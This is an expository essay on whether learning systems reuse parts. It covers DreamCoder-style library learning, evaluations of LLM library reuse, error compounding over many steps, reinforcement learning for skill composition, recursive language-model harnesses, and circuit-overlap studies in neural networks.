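DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, is a program-synthesis system that builds up its own stock of parts. It starts with a few basic operations and a set of tasks, and repeats four steps:

1. **Solve tasks.** The system searches through combinations of operations for programs that fit each task's examples. A neural network suggests which operations to try first.
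2. **Find repeated code.** It looks for pieces that recur in the programs it has found.
3. **Name a piece.** The piece becomes a new operation in a library.
4. **Shorten the programs.** The system rewrites all its programs with the new operation, and keeps the operation only if the library and the programs together become shorter.

It also retrains the neural network on its solutions and on programs that it makes up from the library. Later rounds can then build new routines out of earlier ones. The quantity to minimise in the last step is

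L(library) + L(program 1 | library) + L(program 2 | library) + …,

where L stands for description length. It is a practical version of the conditional complexity K(y | x), for a language in which one can actually measure lengths.

Prim, Dijkstra and Bellman-Ford all contain the same line for updating a key. Counting every word, bracket and punctuation mark as one symbol, the costs are:

```
Written out in each program:
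  if new < key[v]:  key[v] = new,  pred[v] = u        21 symbols

Defined once in the library:
  define relax(u, v, new):
      if new < key[v]:  key[v] = new,  pred[v] = u    31 symbols

Called in each program:
  relax(u, v, new)                                     8 symbols
```

Writing out the line in two programs takes 42 symbols, while using the library takes 31 + 2 × 8 = 47. For three programs, the totals are 63 without the library and 31 + 3 × 8 = 55 with it. A system that has solved only Prim and Dijkstra therefore gains nothing by naming this routine, but it does gain once it has also solved Bellman-Ford.

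In general, if a routine has b symbols, a call c symbols and the heading of the definition d symbols, naming it pays after n uses when

n × (b − c) > b + d.

With c = 8 and d = 10, a 10-symbol routine starts to save symbols only at its eleventh use, while one longer than 26 symbols does so at its second. A routine of 8 symbols or fewer never saves any. Choosing one of N routines takes about log₂ N bits, so doubling the size of the library adds about one bit to every call.

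Shorter programs are also easier to find. Searching for a chain of five operations, each chosen from a set of 20, means trying up to 3.2 million candidates. If three of the five steps are already available as a single operation, the program is a chain of three chosen from 21, which leaves at most 9,261 candidates.

### How often systems reuse their libraries

Later systems replaced DreamCoder's search with a large language model that writes routines and stores them for reuse in other tasks. The papers on two of these systems, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, reported better results in mathematics. LEGO-Prover builds a library of lemmas, small proved statements that help to prove larger ones, and TroVE builds a library of Python functions.

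Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked whether the systems used what they had stored. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas. Only 1,233 of them were offered to the model in its final, successful attempts, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE's final libraries contained 15 learned functions. Across 3,201 test questions, the system reused two of these in correct solutions, one of them once and the other twice.

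They then made reuse impossible. When LEGO-Prover had to solve each of 12 problems with a separate library, it solved one fewer than before. TroVE did better without its library on three of the four branches of mathematics they tested. TroVE had also used more computing power than the plain model in the original comparison. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) gave the plain model as many attempts as TroVE, and its accuracy rose from the published 12% to 24%. TroVE reached 25% after they corrected an error in how it chose its answers.

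Lemmas might still have been useful as templates to copy and adapt. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) tested this by measuring how much of each lemma reappeared in the proofs, allowing for changes. The system adapted lemmas for single proofs, but it drew on the same lemma for two different problems no more often than one would expect from lemmas it had not been shown. One attempt with LEGO-Prover also used about six times as much computing power as one with a simpler method. Given the same total computing power, GPT-4o-mini solved 17.5% of the problems with LEGO-Prover and 35.9% with the simpler method.

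These results are weaker evidence about reuse in general than about the new routines. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions in TroVE's test are too varied, and that standard Python libraries already contain what the questions have in common. A program that calls such a library is still reusing code, though not code that TroVE learned. The language models had also been trained on a great deal of mathematics, so they may not have needed a written copy of a basic fact.

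Newer libraries are used more. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts DreamCoder's cycle to mathematical proofs. The system breaks hard problems into smaller statements, groups similar ones, and prompts a language model to write a general lemma covering each group. It discards lemmas it rarely uses and keeps fewer than 100. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, DreamProver proved 19 of 66 number theory problems from a university competition, compared with 8 for the best earlier system, Hilbert. Across several tests it also used 48% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The lower token use partly answers the criticism about the amount of computing required, but DreamProver and Hilbert differ in more than their libraries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reuse.

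*VeriBase* (2026), which builds libraries for proving that software is correct, provides direct evidence of reuse. Of 661 successful solutions, 173 cited a theorem from the library and 117 cited code from it. In one case, the model GLM 5.2 solved a problem about covering intervals by reusing a routine for finding the largest number in a list, which came from a problem about the occupancy of a waiting room. It took 213 seconds with the library and ran out of time without it.

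High usage doesn't guarantee a benefit, however. In *LAGO* (2026), agents took about 80% of their routines from a library, but the paper cautions that this measures retrieval, not whether the retrieved content helped. Reuse is also very uneven. *SEAR* (2026) reports that the most popular tenth of its robot skills accounted for 40–68% of all uses, and that most of the libraries' contents were never used. Searching a library also takes effort, which *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) warns can exceed what reuse saves. The calculation for `relax` left this effort out. If finding the routine takes an extra five symbols' worth of effort each time, it becomes worthwhile at the fourth use instead of the third.

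### Can scale replace reuse?

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained ordinary neural networks on artificial tasks built from known parts, or modules. Each module was a table of numbers, and a weighted sum of several modules gave the parameters of a small network that the trained networks had to imitate. A typical instruction was "use module A and module B". The design of the trained networks did not reflect the division into modules.

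The network also succeeded on combinations it had not trained on, provided it was large enough and had trained on enough tasks. When each task used three of 16 parts, it accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs with each of six ways of describing the tasks. The number of training tasks the network needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that engineers must build the parts into a network. It is a weaker objection to the claim that broad competence requires reuse, because the large networks seem to have discovered the parts. Redhardt and colleagues could read off which parts a task contained from the network's internal activity, using a simple linear formula. (This doesn't settle whether the network has one mechanism for each part or several copies, which is a question for research on network internals.)

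They also proved that a network can approximate all the combinations to within an error of ε with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to

1/√ε + M,

where M is the number of parts. With five parts per task, going from 16 to 32 parts increases the number of possible selections from 4,368 to 201,376, but at most roughly doubles the neurons in this estimate. Memorising every combination would take far more. A network that tends towards simple solutions should therefore come to favour the one that uses the parts as M grows.

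Scale works only if the training tasks cover the parts well. Every part has to occur in training, and no group of parts can be kept separate from the rest. If parts 1 to 8 never appear in the same task as parts 9 to 16, the network has no examples of how the two groups interact. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) similarly found that the variety of combinations in a set of images mattered more than the number of images. When *-CFQ* (2020) enlarged the CFQ dataset, more examples kept improving accuracy on new combinations, but the new combinations remained difficult at every size.

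The tasks were also easier to combine than most, because their parts are simply added together and the order doesn't matter. In a chain of five steps, by contrast, each step changes the input to the next.

### Collections of narrow heuristics

A system might instead rely on many rules of thumb, each good for a narrow range of problems. This is more plausible than it seems from the count of 3.2 million chains, because real tasks are not equally common. If the second most common chain occurs half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on, then the most common 1% of chains account for about 70% of all use. A system that had memorised only those 32,000 chains would seem broadly competent to most of its users, even though it would fail on the other 99%.

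A collection of heuristics can also cope with some new combinations. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) analyses a learner that substitutes one expression for another. Suppose Ann's mother and Bob's aunt are the same person. If the learner has seen several questions about them with the same answers, such as where she lives and when she was born, it treats the two phrases as interchangeable. It can then answer a new question about Ann's mother from what it has seen about Bob's aunt, without working out who she is. But it can answer new questions only through such substitutions, so it fails when a phrase has too few questions and answers in common with any other.

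A reusable part differs from a heuristic mainly in that the learner can combine it with others. If the learner applies one heuristic per problem and each handles 1,000 chains, an extra heuristic adds at most 1,000. If the learner has 20 parts and can feed the output of any part into any part, including itself, a twenty-first part adds 21⁵ − 20⁵ = 884,101 chains of five.

Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a system that lies between the two. It uses hand-written pattern-matchers to guide a search for short programs that describe each puzzle, and has no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. That score is remarkable for so little computation, but far below those of the best entries.

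### Tasks that do not split

Some tasks have no useful parts. If someone assigned an output at random to each of the 3.2 million chains, the only way to do well would be to learn the whole list. Less extreme examples are common. Nothing about the word "France" helps you work out that its capital is Paris, and the meaning of "kick the bucket" doesn't come from kicking or from buckets. Redhardt and colleagues exclude purely context-sensitive combinations from their task families by requiring that the length of the shortest program that builds a task from its parts not grow exponentially with the number of parts per task.

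Tasks like naming the capital of France limit what reuse can achieve, but they don't favour any other method, since every learner has to be told the answer. A more serious difficulty is that some tasks have structure but no obvious parts. A forecaster can predict tomorrow's temperature fairly well from similar days in the past, because similar conditions usually lead to similar weather. A learner can use this kind of regularity with limited data and without composition.

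A learner may also lack some of the parts it needs. According to Faisal, the next ARC test will target problems that require new ideas and not just known ones. A learner will fail on these if it can only recombine the parts it has, so it will have to invent the missing part or be given it.

No one has measured what share of the tasks people care about can be split into reusable parts, and the answer would depend on what counts as a part.

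### What the proofs of 2026 add

In 2026, AI systems helped to prove some famous conjectures. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that in any graph where no single edge is the only link between two parts, one can choose a collection of loops that together use every edge exactly twice. Faisal also mentions that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

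Unlike the answers to many benchmark questions, the complete proof of an open conjecture cannot have been in the training data, so the systems must have produced something new. But every proof applies known rules and earlier results in steps, however it was found, so the reusable parts in a proof don't imply that the network that wrote it has reusable parts too.

The proofs are also a poor test of whether broad competence from limited data requires reuse. Models train on an enormous amount of mathematics, so their data is not very limited. Even a successful proof doesn't show that reuse was necessary. Testing that would require training a similar system on the same data, preventing it from reusing what it learns, and seeing whether it fails.

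A proof also doesn't show that a model is broadly competent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games untrained people can solve. OpenAI reports that the model's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, so the low score was partly due to the set-up. Three times 7.78% would still be far below human level.

Counting does rule out blind search as an explanation. If a proof has 100 steps and there are 20 options at each, there are about 10¹³⁰ candidates, far too many for any computer to try. The models must have learned from other mathematics which steps were worth trying. They could have learned a stock of reusable methods or a very large collection of narrower habits, and the finished proofs are compatible with both.

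## Learning the parts and learning to combine them

In experiments, models can often do every part of a problem and still get the whole problem wrong. Small errors that add up over many steps explain some of these failures, but not all. Counting the parts a learner has mastered can therefore overstate its ability, because 20 parts can form 3.2 million chains of five, and the learner may not be able to carry out all of them.

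### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single wrong step makes the answer wrong. It then gets an n-step calculation right with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 97% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% | 74% | 37% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% | 0.6% |

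Bellman-Ford and Dijkstra's algorithm perform the same task, but on the four-vertex example graph Bellman-Ford relaxes edges 30 times and Dijkstra's algorithm does so five times. If a network relaxes an edge correctly 99% of the time, it will get every relaxation right in 74% of Bellman-Ford runs and 95% of Dijkstra runs.

However, Bellman-Ford can recover from some mistakes. If the network forgets to relax the edge from A to B in the first sweep, B's key is too high for a while, but the second sweep relaxes the edge again and corrects it. Dijkstra's algorithm never returns to A, so B ends up with a distance of 7 instead of 4. (Neither algorithm can correct a key that is too low.)

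Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, include recovery in the calculation. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step, and c the highest chance that a step after a mistake arrives at the right value anyway. The probability sₙ of having the right value after n steps then satisfies

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε) · sₙ₋₁ + c · (1 − sₙ₋₁).

As the calculation gets longer, this bound approaches c / (c + ε). Dziri and colleagues assume that c is tiny, because a model that has made a mistake would get back to the right value only by luck, so accuracy falls to almost zero. But a model can also recover by checking its work. If it repairs half of its mistakes at the next step, c is 0.5, and with an error rate of 5% the bound levels off at 91%.

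"Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) tested the language models of the time on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 got 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right. GPT-3, fine-tuned on about 1.8 million multiplications, was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included the intermediate steps.

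Dziri and colleagues then compared the models' written steps with the correct ones. Correct calculations from wrong inputs were usually more common than wrong calculations from correct inputs. They concluded that the models could do single steps but not compose them. This evidence is weak, because one early mistake makes many later inputs wrong even for a model that composes perfectly. A better reason to doubt that the models can compose steps is that 82.3% of the correct answers to one kind of multiplication had a mistake in the working. The models must have reached many of these answers in some other way, perhaps by recalling similar problems.

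Dziri and colleagues suggested that transformers might be inherently limited in compositional tasks. Language models have since helped to prove famous conjectures. One wrong step can invalidate a proof, so the newer models must either make far fewer mistakes or correct most of them.

### States that single-step training never shows

The formula pⁿ treats every step as equally hard. But earlier steps determine the state that a later step starts from, and they can produce states that are rare or absent in single-step training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which the task is to insert the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on into an empty list, one at a time. Suppose there are 30 numbers, and a model does every insertion correctly except the last, when the list already holds 29. If a test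 of single insertions includes each of the 30 equally often, the model scores 97%. The formula then predicts 36% on the whole task, but the true score is zero because every run reaches the one state the model cannot handle.

They also prove a general bound:

probability of failure ≤ C × (error rate on single steps).

C is the largest ratio, across all states, of the average number of times a correct run visits a state to that state's share of the single-step examples. If states appear in the examples in the same proportions as in correct runs, C equals the number of steps. With 30 steps and an error rate of 1%, the model then fails at most 30% of the time, close to the 26% implied by pⁿ. If some state is ten times rarer in the examples than in correct runs, C is 300 and the bound rises to 300%, which is too high to guarantee anything.

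This could easily happen with the graph algorithms. Someone might train a network on single relaxations with random numbers as keys. But Bellman-Ford starts with a key of infinity at every vertex except the source, so the network would face an unfamiliar input at the first step.

The bound is also optimistic because it assumes that a model handles a step the same way on its own as within a longer problem.

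### Single operations and whole tasks

He and colleagues tested how much single-step training helps with longer tasks. They describe each task by a dependency graph, in which every node is one use of a skill (a subroutine, in the terms used here) and an arrow from one node to another means that the second needs the first one's output. They distinguish three levels of difficulty:

| Level | Dependency graph | Example | Added difficulty |
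|---|---|---|---|
| I | One skill repeated in a chain | Insert several items | Staying correct for many steps |
| II | Several skills in a chain | Mix insertions and deletions | Switching between skills |
| III | Branches that merge | Build a segment tree | Combining results from separate branches |

The tasks for the first two levels use five common data structures, such as arrays, hash maps and binary search trees. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the array [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, and the model has to return the final array, [2, 5, 4, 3].

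A segment tree summarises a list by repeatedly splitting it in half and then merging the results. For the list [2, −5, 4, 1], the model finds that the left half sums to −3 and the right half to 5, then merges these into a total of 2. It must also keep three other values for each stretch of the list. By the time it has finished the right half, the result for the left half may be far back in its written reasoning.

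He et al. used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on single steps and another on composed tasks. Each copy made several attempts at each problem and was rewarded only for correct final answers. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30. A problem's length is the initial size of its data structure and, in composed tasks at the first two levels, also the number of operations.

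Training on single steps did not reliably help with composed tasks. At Level I, it improved single insertions but gave only marginal gains on chains of them. At Level II, it gave little or no gain on chains, and two other models, OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1, showed the same pattern. At Level III, the model was almost perfect on single steps, but its accuracy on whole trees soon fell to nearly zero as the lists grew. Training on composed tasks worked much better at all three levels, though accuracy on segment trees still dropped sharply with length. Training on composed tasks also made the model about as good at single steps as training on them directly.

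Transfer from composed tasks to single steps is easier to explain than the reverse, because every composed task begins with a single step. If a mistake in that step always ruins the answer, a model that solves 90% of composed tasks can get at most 10% of first steps wrong. Success on single steps doesn't similarly guarantee success on composed tasks. At Level III, for example, the model often has to choose which branch to work on next, and single-step problems give it no practice in making that choice.

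The comparison between the two kinds of training is slightly uneven. Both copies trained on the same number of problems, but a composed problem at Level II contains 5 to 10 operations, so the copy trained on composed problems trained on several times as many operations. Its data structures were also larger, because insertions make up about 70% of the operations. An array that starts with ten items ends with 14 on average, whereas a single-step problem never starts with more than ten. Some of the advantage at the first two levels may therefore come from more varied practice. This doesn't explain Level III well, because the copy trained on single steps had already learned them almost completely.

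Composed training helped less when a task required a new skill. He et al. trained models to build binary search trees and graphs from single numbers, then tested them on versions with points in a plane. The new trees require splitting points along a chosen coordinate, which the models had not practised. He et al. also tested the models on versions told as stories about patients booking appointments and spaceships travelling between planets. The gains were modest on all of these versions. Training directly on the tasks with points helped much more.

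They found the same asymmetry in a small test of tool use, where a model trained on requests that need one function call did poorly on requests that need several. But a typical multi-call request is for the weather in several cities, where no call depends on the result of another. The test therefore shows that models trained on single calls may not learn to make several, which is a simpler problem than composition.

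### Rewarding combinations

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reach the more hopeful conclusion that reinforcement learning can teach a model to compose functions it already knows. They invented names for 25 functions that change strings of letters. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, so it turns "tiheass" into "tiheas". Llama 3.1 first learned each function from worked examples, then practised with reinforcement learning on either single functions or pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)). The test problems used only functions that it had not practised in this second stage.

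After practising single functions, the model solved about 90% of single-function problems. If compounding errors were the only problem, it should have solved 81% of pairs and 73% of triples, but it solved fewer than 25% of pairs and almost no triples. The researchers had another model classify its answers to problems with three functions. By that classification, the first model ignored the composition altogether in more than half of them, for instance by applying only one function, and misread how the functions fitted together in most of the others.

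After training on pairs, the model correctly solved 64% of pairs, almost 30% of triples and 15% of chains of four. It no longer ignored the composition, and most of its remaining mistakes were in applying single functions. Compounding of these mistakes doesn't fully explain the drop on longer chains, since 64% on pairs implies 80% per function, which would give 51% on triples rather than almost 30%. One possible reason for the gap is that some functions lengthen the string, which makes the next step harder.

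The method of training mattered too. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned another copy on its own correct solutions to the same pairs. It reached only 15% on pairs and never more than 2.6% on triples.

The ability to compose also carried over to Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills solved 17% of problems with three numbers. After practising pairs of string functions, with no reinforcement learning on Countdown, it solved 35%. A model that had practised the same pairs but had never learned the Countdown skills failed completely.

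These results are consistent with those of He and colleagues. In both experiments, practising single steps did little for combinations, and practising short combinations helped with longer ones. The failure on Countdown when the basic skills were missing also fits He and colleagues' finding that training on combinations transfers poorly to tasks that need new skills. Yuan and colleagues add that a model can learn to compose with one set of functions and apply that skill to another set, as long as it knows the functions. They suggest that this is why practising separate skills did so little for combined problems in OMEGA, the mathematics test by Sun and colleagues.

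*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar effect on problems made by joining existing ones, so that each requires the answer to the one before. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 40% on chains of three problems. Training on pairs raised this to 69%. A 30-billion-parameter model improved from 58% to 78%.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach composition to a model that has never seen an example of it. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned a small model on arithmetic problems and then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. The reinforcement learning helped considerably when the fine-tuning had included chains of two, but not at all when it hadn't, even though the model knew the separate skills. They describe this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

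The difference may come from where training started. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three. If a model solves such a chain once in a thousand attempts and gets eight attempts per problem, it will have no success to learn from on more than 99% of problems. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by starting Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model on pairs.

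In at least one case, practising skills separately was also enough. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model wrote programs to simulate bouncing objects. It practised six kinds of problem separately, such as moving boxes and gravity, and could then solve problems that combined them, which it could rarely do before. But each practice problem probably required a complete simulation, so the model may already have practised fitting parts of a program together. Even after this training, it failed on problems with qualitatively new kinds of motion.

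Yuan and colleagues' experiment is evidence against critics' claim that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. If that were true, the original model should catch up when given enough attempts. Instead, on chains of five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model on an artificial system of rules for rewriting symbols, where they knew all the training data. Reinforcement learning led it to solve problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

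Models learn some combinations more easily than others, even at the same length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) drew the solutions to Countdown problems as trees, with each operation joining two smaller results. After reinforcement learning, models could produce trees of shapes absent from training, which suggests that they were reusing smaller calculations. They learned balanced trees, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deep, lopsided ones. Right-heavy trees, such as a − (b × (c + d)), remained difficult, perhaps because a model that writes from left to right has to begin such an expression before it has worked out the rest.

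### A program around the model

Another approach is to have an ordinary program do part of the combining. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, study recursive language models, which use Python to process a long text instead of reading it all at once. The text is stored as a variable, and the model writes code that cuts it into pieces, calls a language model on each piece, and combines the answers.

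For example, suppose a file contains thousands of questions, and the task is to count how many are about places. The code can send the questions to the language model in small batches to be labelled, then count those labelled as being about places. A longer file requires more batches, but each batch looks much like those in a shorter file. Zhang and colleagues describe such calls as "locally in-distribution". In terms of He and colleagues' bound, splitting the file keeps the model away from states that are rare in its training. Mistakes also do less damage than in a chain, because a wrong label in one batch doesn't change the input to the next.

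They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning on a mixture of six short tasks and tested it on much longer versions. The table gives scores between 0 and 1 before and after training. "Code only" means the model could write programs but not call a language model from them.

| Task | Length compared with training | Model alone | Code only | Code and model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
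| Finding hidden passages (MRCRv2) | 64 times | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.56 | 0.02 → 0.88 |
| Searching a graph (GraphWalks) | 2–8 times | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.14 → 0.84 | 0.30 → 0.98 |
| Mixed questions (LongBench Pro) | 8 times | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.26 → 0.40 |
| Labelling and counting (OOLONG) | 8 times | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.14 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.60 |
| Finding pairs (OOLONG-Pairs) | 4 times | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.10 → 0.34 | 0.18 → 0.75 |
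| Choosing the best answer (Ada-LEval) | 16 times | 0.28 → 0.36 | 0.16 → 0.32 | 0.24 → 0.46 |

Each test has only 20 to 115 questions, but several of the differences are very large. Code alone produced most of the gain in searching a graph, because the same few lines of Python work on a graph of any size. Code did not help with labelling questions, which requires understanding them.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models in one domain and tested them in another that calls for a similar strategy. They went from categorising questions to detecting spam, from matching writing styles to matching mathematics problems, and from opinions on Twitter to errors in chatbot transcripts. The recursive set-up transferred best in all three cases. Training on the mixture of six short tasks also raised the scores in these new domains, from 0.36 to 0.56 on spam, from 0.12 to 0.30 on mathematics and from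 0.07 to 0.19 on transcripts. The model alone gained at most 0.04. The final scores on mathematics and transcripts are still low.

The program combines the parts of a task. A loop that works for ten batches works for a thousand, and the model doesn't have to keep track of them. But the model writes the program, so it has to decide how to split the problem. The results suggest that both contribute, because the recursive set-up did poorly on most tasks before training, and training the model without it achieved little. The researchers also helped by giving the model instructions on how to divide up work. Removing the most detailed instructions changed the results little except on MRCRv2, where the model learned a method that didn't work on longer texts.

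The explanation that each call looks familiar is harder to test. Zhang and colleagues take reliable answers from the model as evidence that the calls are familiar, but don't check whether similar calls occurred in its training data. Their explanation is therefore close to the claim that the method works when the model can do each part.

The model also needs to find a good way to split the problem. Training a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the six short tasks raised its average score on eight harder benchmarks only from 46.1 to 48.5. Fine-tuning it on artificial tasks designed for those benchmarks raised the score to 58.5. But Claude Opus 5.5 had designed these tasks around a suitable way to split each kind of problem, so Qwen didn't have to find one.

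In a final experiment, the fine-tuned model had to solve four problems in a row, receiving each one only after solving the last. It solved 97.5% of these problems when given them separately, so it would have completed 90% of the sequences if compounding errors were the only difficulty. It completed only 55%, even with two attempts at each problem. The program allowed it to solve one problem and hand the rest to a fresh copy of itself, but by default it worked through all four in one long record. Telling it to hand over the rest lowered its success rate to 47%. After fine-tuning on examples of handing over, it completed 78%.

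## Whether a network reuses one mechanism or learns copies

A network that solves new combinations of parts may have one mechanism for each part, or it may have learned several copies of the same part. For chains of five steps chosen from 20 parts, a network without copies needs 20 mechanisms, and one with a separate copy for each position needs 100. Learning the copies takes about five times as many examples, but still far fewer than memorising every chain. Missing copies are a more serious problem. If sorting never comes last in the training examples, the network has no copy of it for the last position, so it will fail on chains that end with sorting even though it sorts correctly in other positions.

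Test scores can't distinguish a network that reuses one mechanism from one that has learned every copy it needs. Researchers therefore switch off parts of the network, or move activity from one run to another, and see how the answers change.

### What reuse can mean

Reuse can mean three things, all illustrated by the line of code that relaxes an edge. First, two tasks can share one mechanism, as when Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman-Ford both call the same `relax` routine. In a neural network, this means that both tasks depend on the same learned weights. Second, the tasks can use separate copies that compute the same function, as when a programmer pastes the line into both programs. Third, the output of one task's mechanism may be usable in the other task. For example, a distance from Bellman-Ford can replace one in a run of Dijkstra's algorithm if both programs store distances in the same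 format.

None of these implies another. The same processor runs a spreadsheet and a video game, so shared hardware doesn't make two computations alike. Two copies of `relax` do the same job, but if one stores distances in miles and the other in kilometres, they can't exchange results. Prim's keys generally differ from Dijkstra's, but in the four-vertex example they are identical after both programs remove A, so the programs could swap keys at that point without changing either result.

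### Two sums, two adders

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber ran the first sharp test of whether networks share weights. They trained networks to take four numbers, a, b, c and d, and output the last two digits of a + b and of c + d. The two sums had separate input and output neurons, but a single adder could have computed both.

To find the weights that each sum needs, they used a mask, a list with a one for each weight to keep and a zero for each weight to remove. They froze the trained weights and adjusted only the mask, to keep as few weights as possible while the network still computed a + b correctly. Inverting the mask removes the weights that a + b needs. If the network uses the same adder for both sums, removing them should also ruin c + d.

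The researchers tested recurrent networks and feedforward networks, in which information passes through each layer once. A feedforward network can't use one adder for two sums at once, so the researchers gave it one pair of numbers at a time, with zeros in place of the other pair. Guessing would be 1% accurate.

| Network | Weights removed | a + b correct | c + d correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | None | 100% | 100% |
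| Feedforward | Those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| Recurrent | Those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| Recurrent | Those for c + d | 99% | 2% |

The networks had learned two adders. In another experiment, networks learned to add and multiply using the same input and output neurons for both operations. The two operations shared more weights in the outer layers than in the middle layers, where most of the calculation happens. Csordás and colleagues concluded that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

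Their explanation is that routing is hard to learn. For a network to use one adder for both sums, its earlier layers have to bring either pair of numbers to the same neurons in the same format, and its later layers have to send the result to the right output. But in an ordinary network, the weights that move a number also transform it, and training apparently produces a second adder more easily than this kind of routing.

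The same thing happened when a network learned to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled in a different order for each task. A new first layer could undo the scrambling and leave the later layers unchanged. The researchers froze the weights from each task and let the next task use them, but the tasks shared few weights until the network ran out of free weights. Starting the masks with a strong bias towards old weights did produce substantial sharing in the later layers, so reuse was possible but ordinary training didn't favour it.

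Csordás and colleagues also looked for copies in networks that could handle all of SCAN's commands. They trained a mask on the training set of the "jump" test, which contains "jump" only on its own. With only the remaining weights, the networks did poorly on longer commands with "jump", and in the recurrent network the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for that action. They take this as evidence that particular combinations have their own weights. However, the mask is trained to keep as few weights as possible while still handling the training commands, so it may remove some that the full network uses as part of a general rule.

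### Making networks share

Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, distinguish reusing a result from reusing an operation. If several outputs depend on a + b, a feedforward network can compute it once and use the result for all of them. But if the network has to compute a + b and c + d in the same pass, it has to learn addition twice, because each weight has a fixed place in the network. Transformers are less restricted, since they apply the same weights at every position in a text. Most still have separate weights in each layer, so an operation needed both early and late in one pass has to exist twice.

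Ordinary training doesn't always lead networks to reuse results either. Patil and colleagues trained networks on a logical function whose 16 outputs all depend on three intermediate results and then on two. Networks with more neurons than necessary spread the computation over nearly all of them. When the researchers repeatedly removed the least important neurons and connections and retrained the network, its structure came to resemble the function's.

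*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* also put pressure on a network to use few weights. This 2026 paper extracted the parts that add, multiply and square, then recombined them in two ways, without retraining, to compute a(a + b). One arrangement adds a and b, then multiplies the result by a. The other computes a² and ab separately, then adds them. Here the output of one learned part becomes the input of another, although the researchers specified the connections.

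### Names and colours in GPT-2

Evidence that language models share mechanisms across tasks comes mostly from research on circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that causally accounts for its behaviour on a task. In a transformer, the components are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which are layers of neurons that process each position separately.

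Researchers can find a circuit by ablation, which means replacing a component's activity with zero or with its average and checking whether the answer gets worse. Another method is activation patching, which uses two prompts with different answers. One prompt might be "Matthew and Robert had fun at school. Robert gave a ring to", where the next word should be "Matthew". In the other prompt, Matthew gives the ring and the answer is "Robert". Researchers record the model's activity on both, then run one prompt again with a single component's activity copied from the other. If the answer changes, that component carries information about who gave the ring.

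Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used a refined version of patching to compare this task with one about colours. For example, the model reads that a table holds a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of the pencil. In GPT-2 Medium, the two circuits had 25 attention heads in common. Four more belonged only to the circuit for names and three only to the one for colours, so the overlap was

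25 / (25 + 4 + 3) = 78%.

This measure, the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit, is called the Jaccard index or intersection over union.

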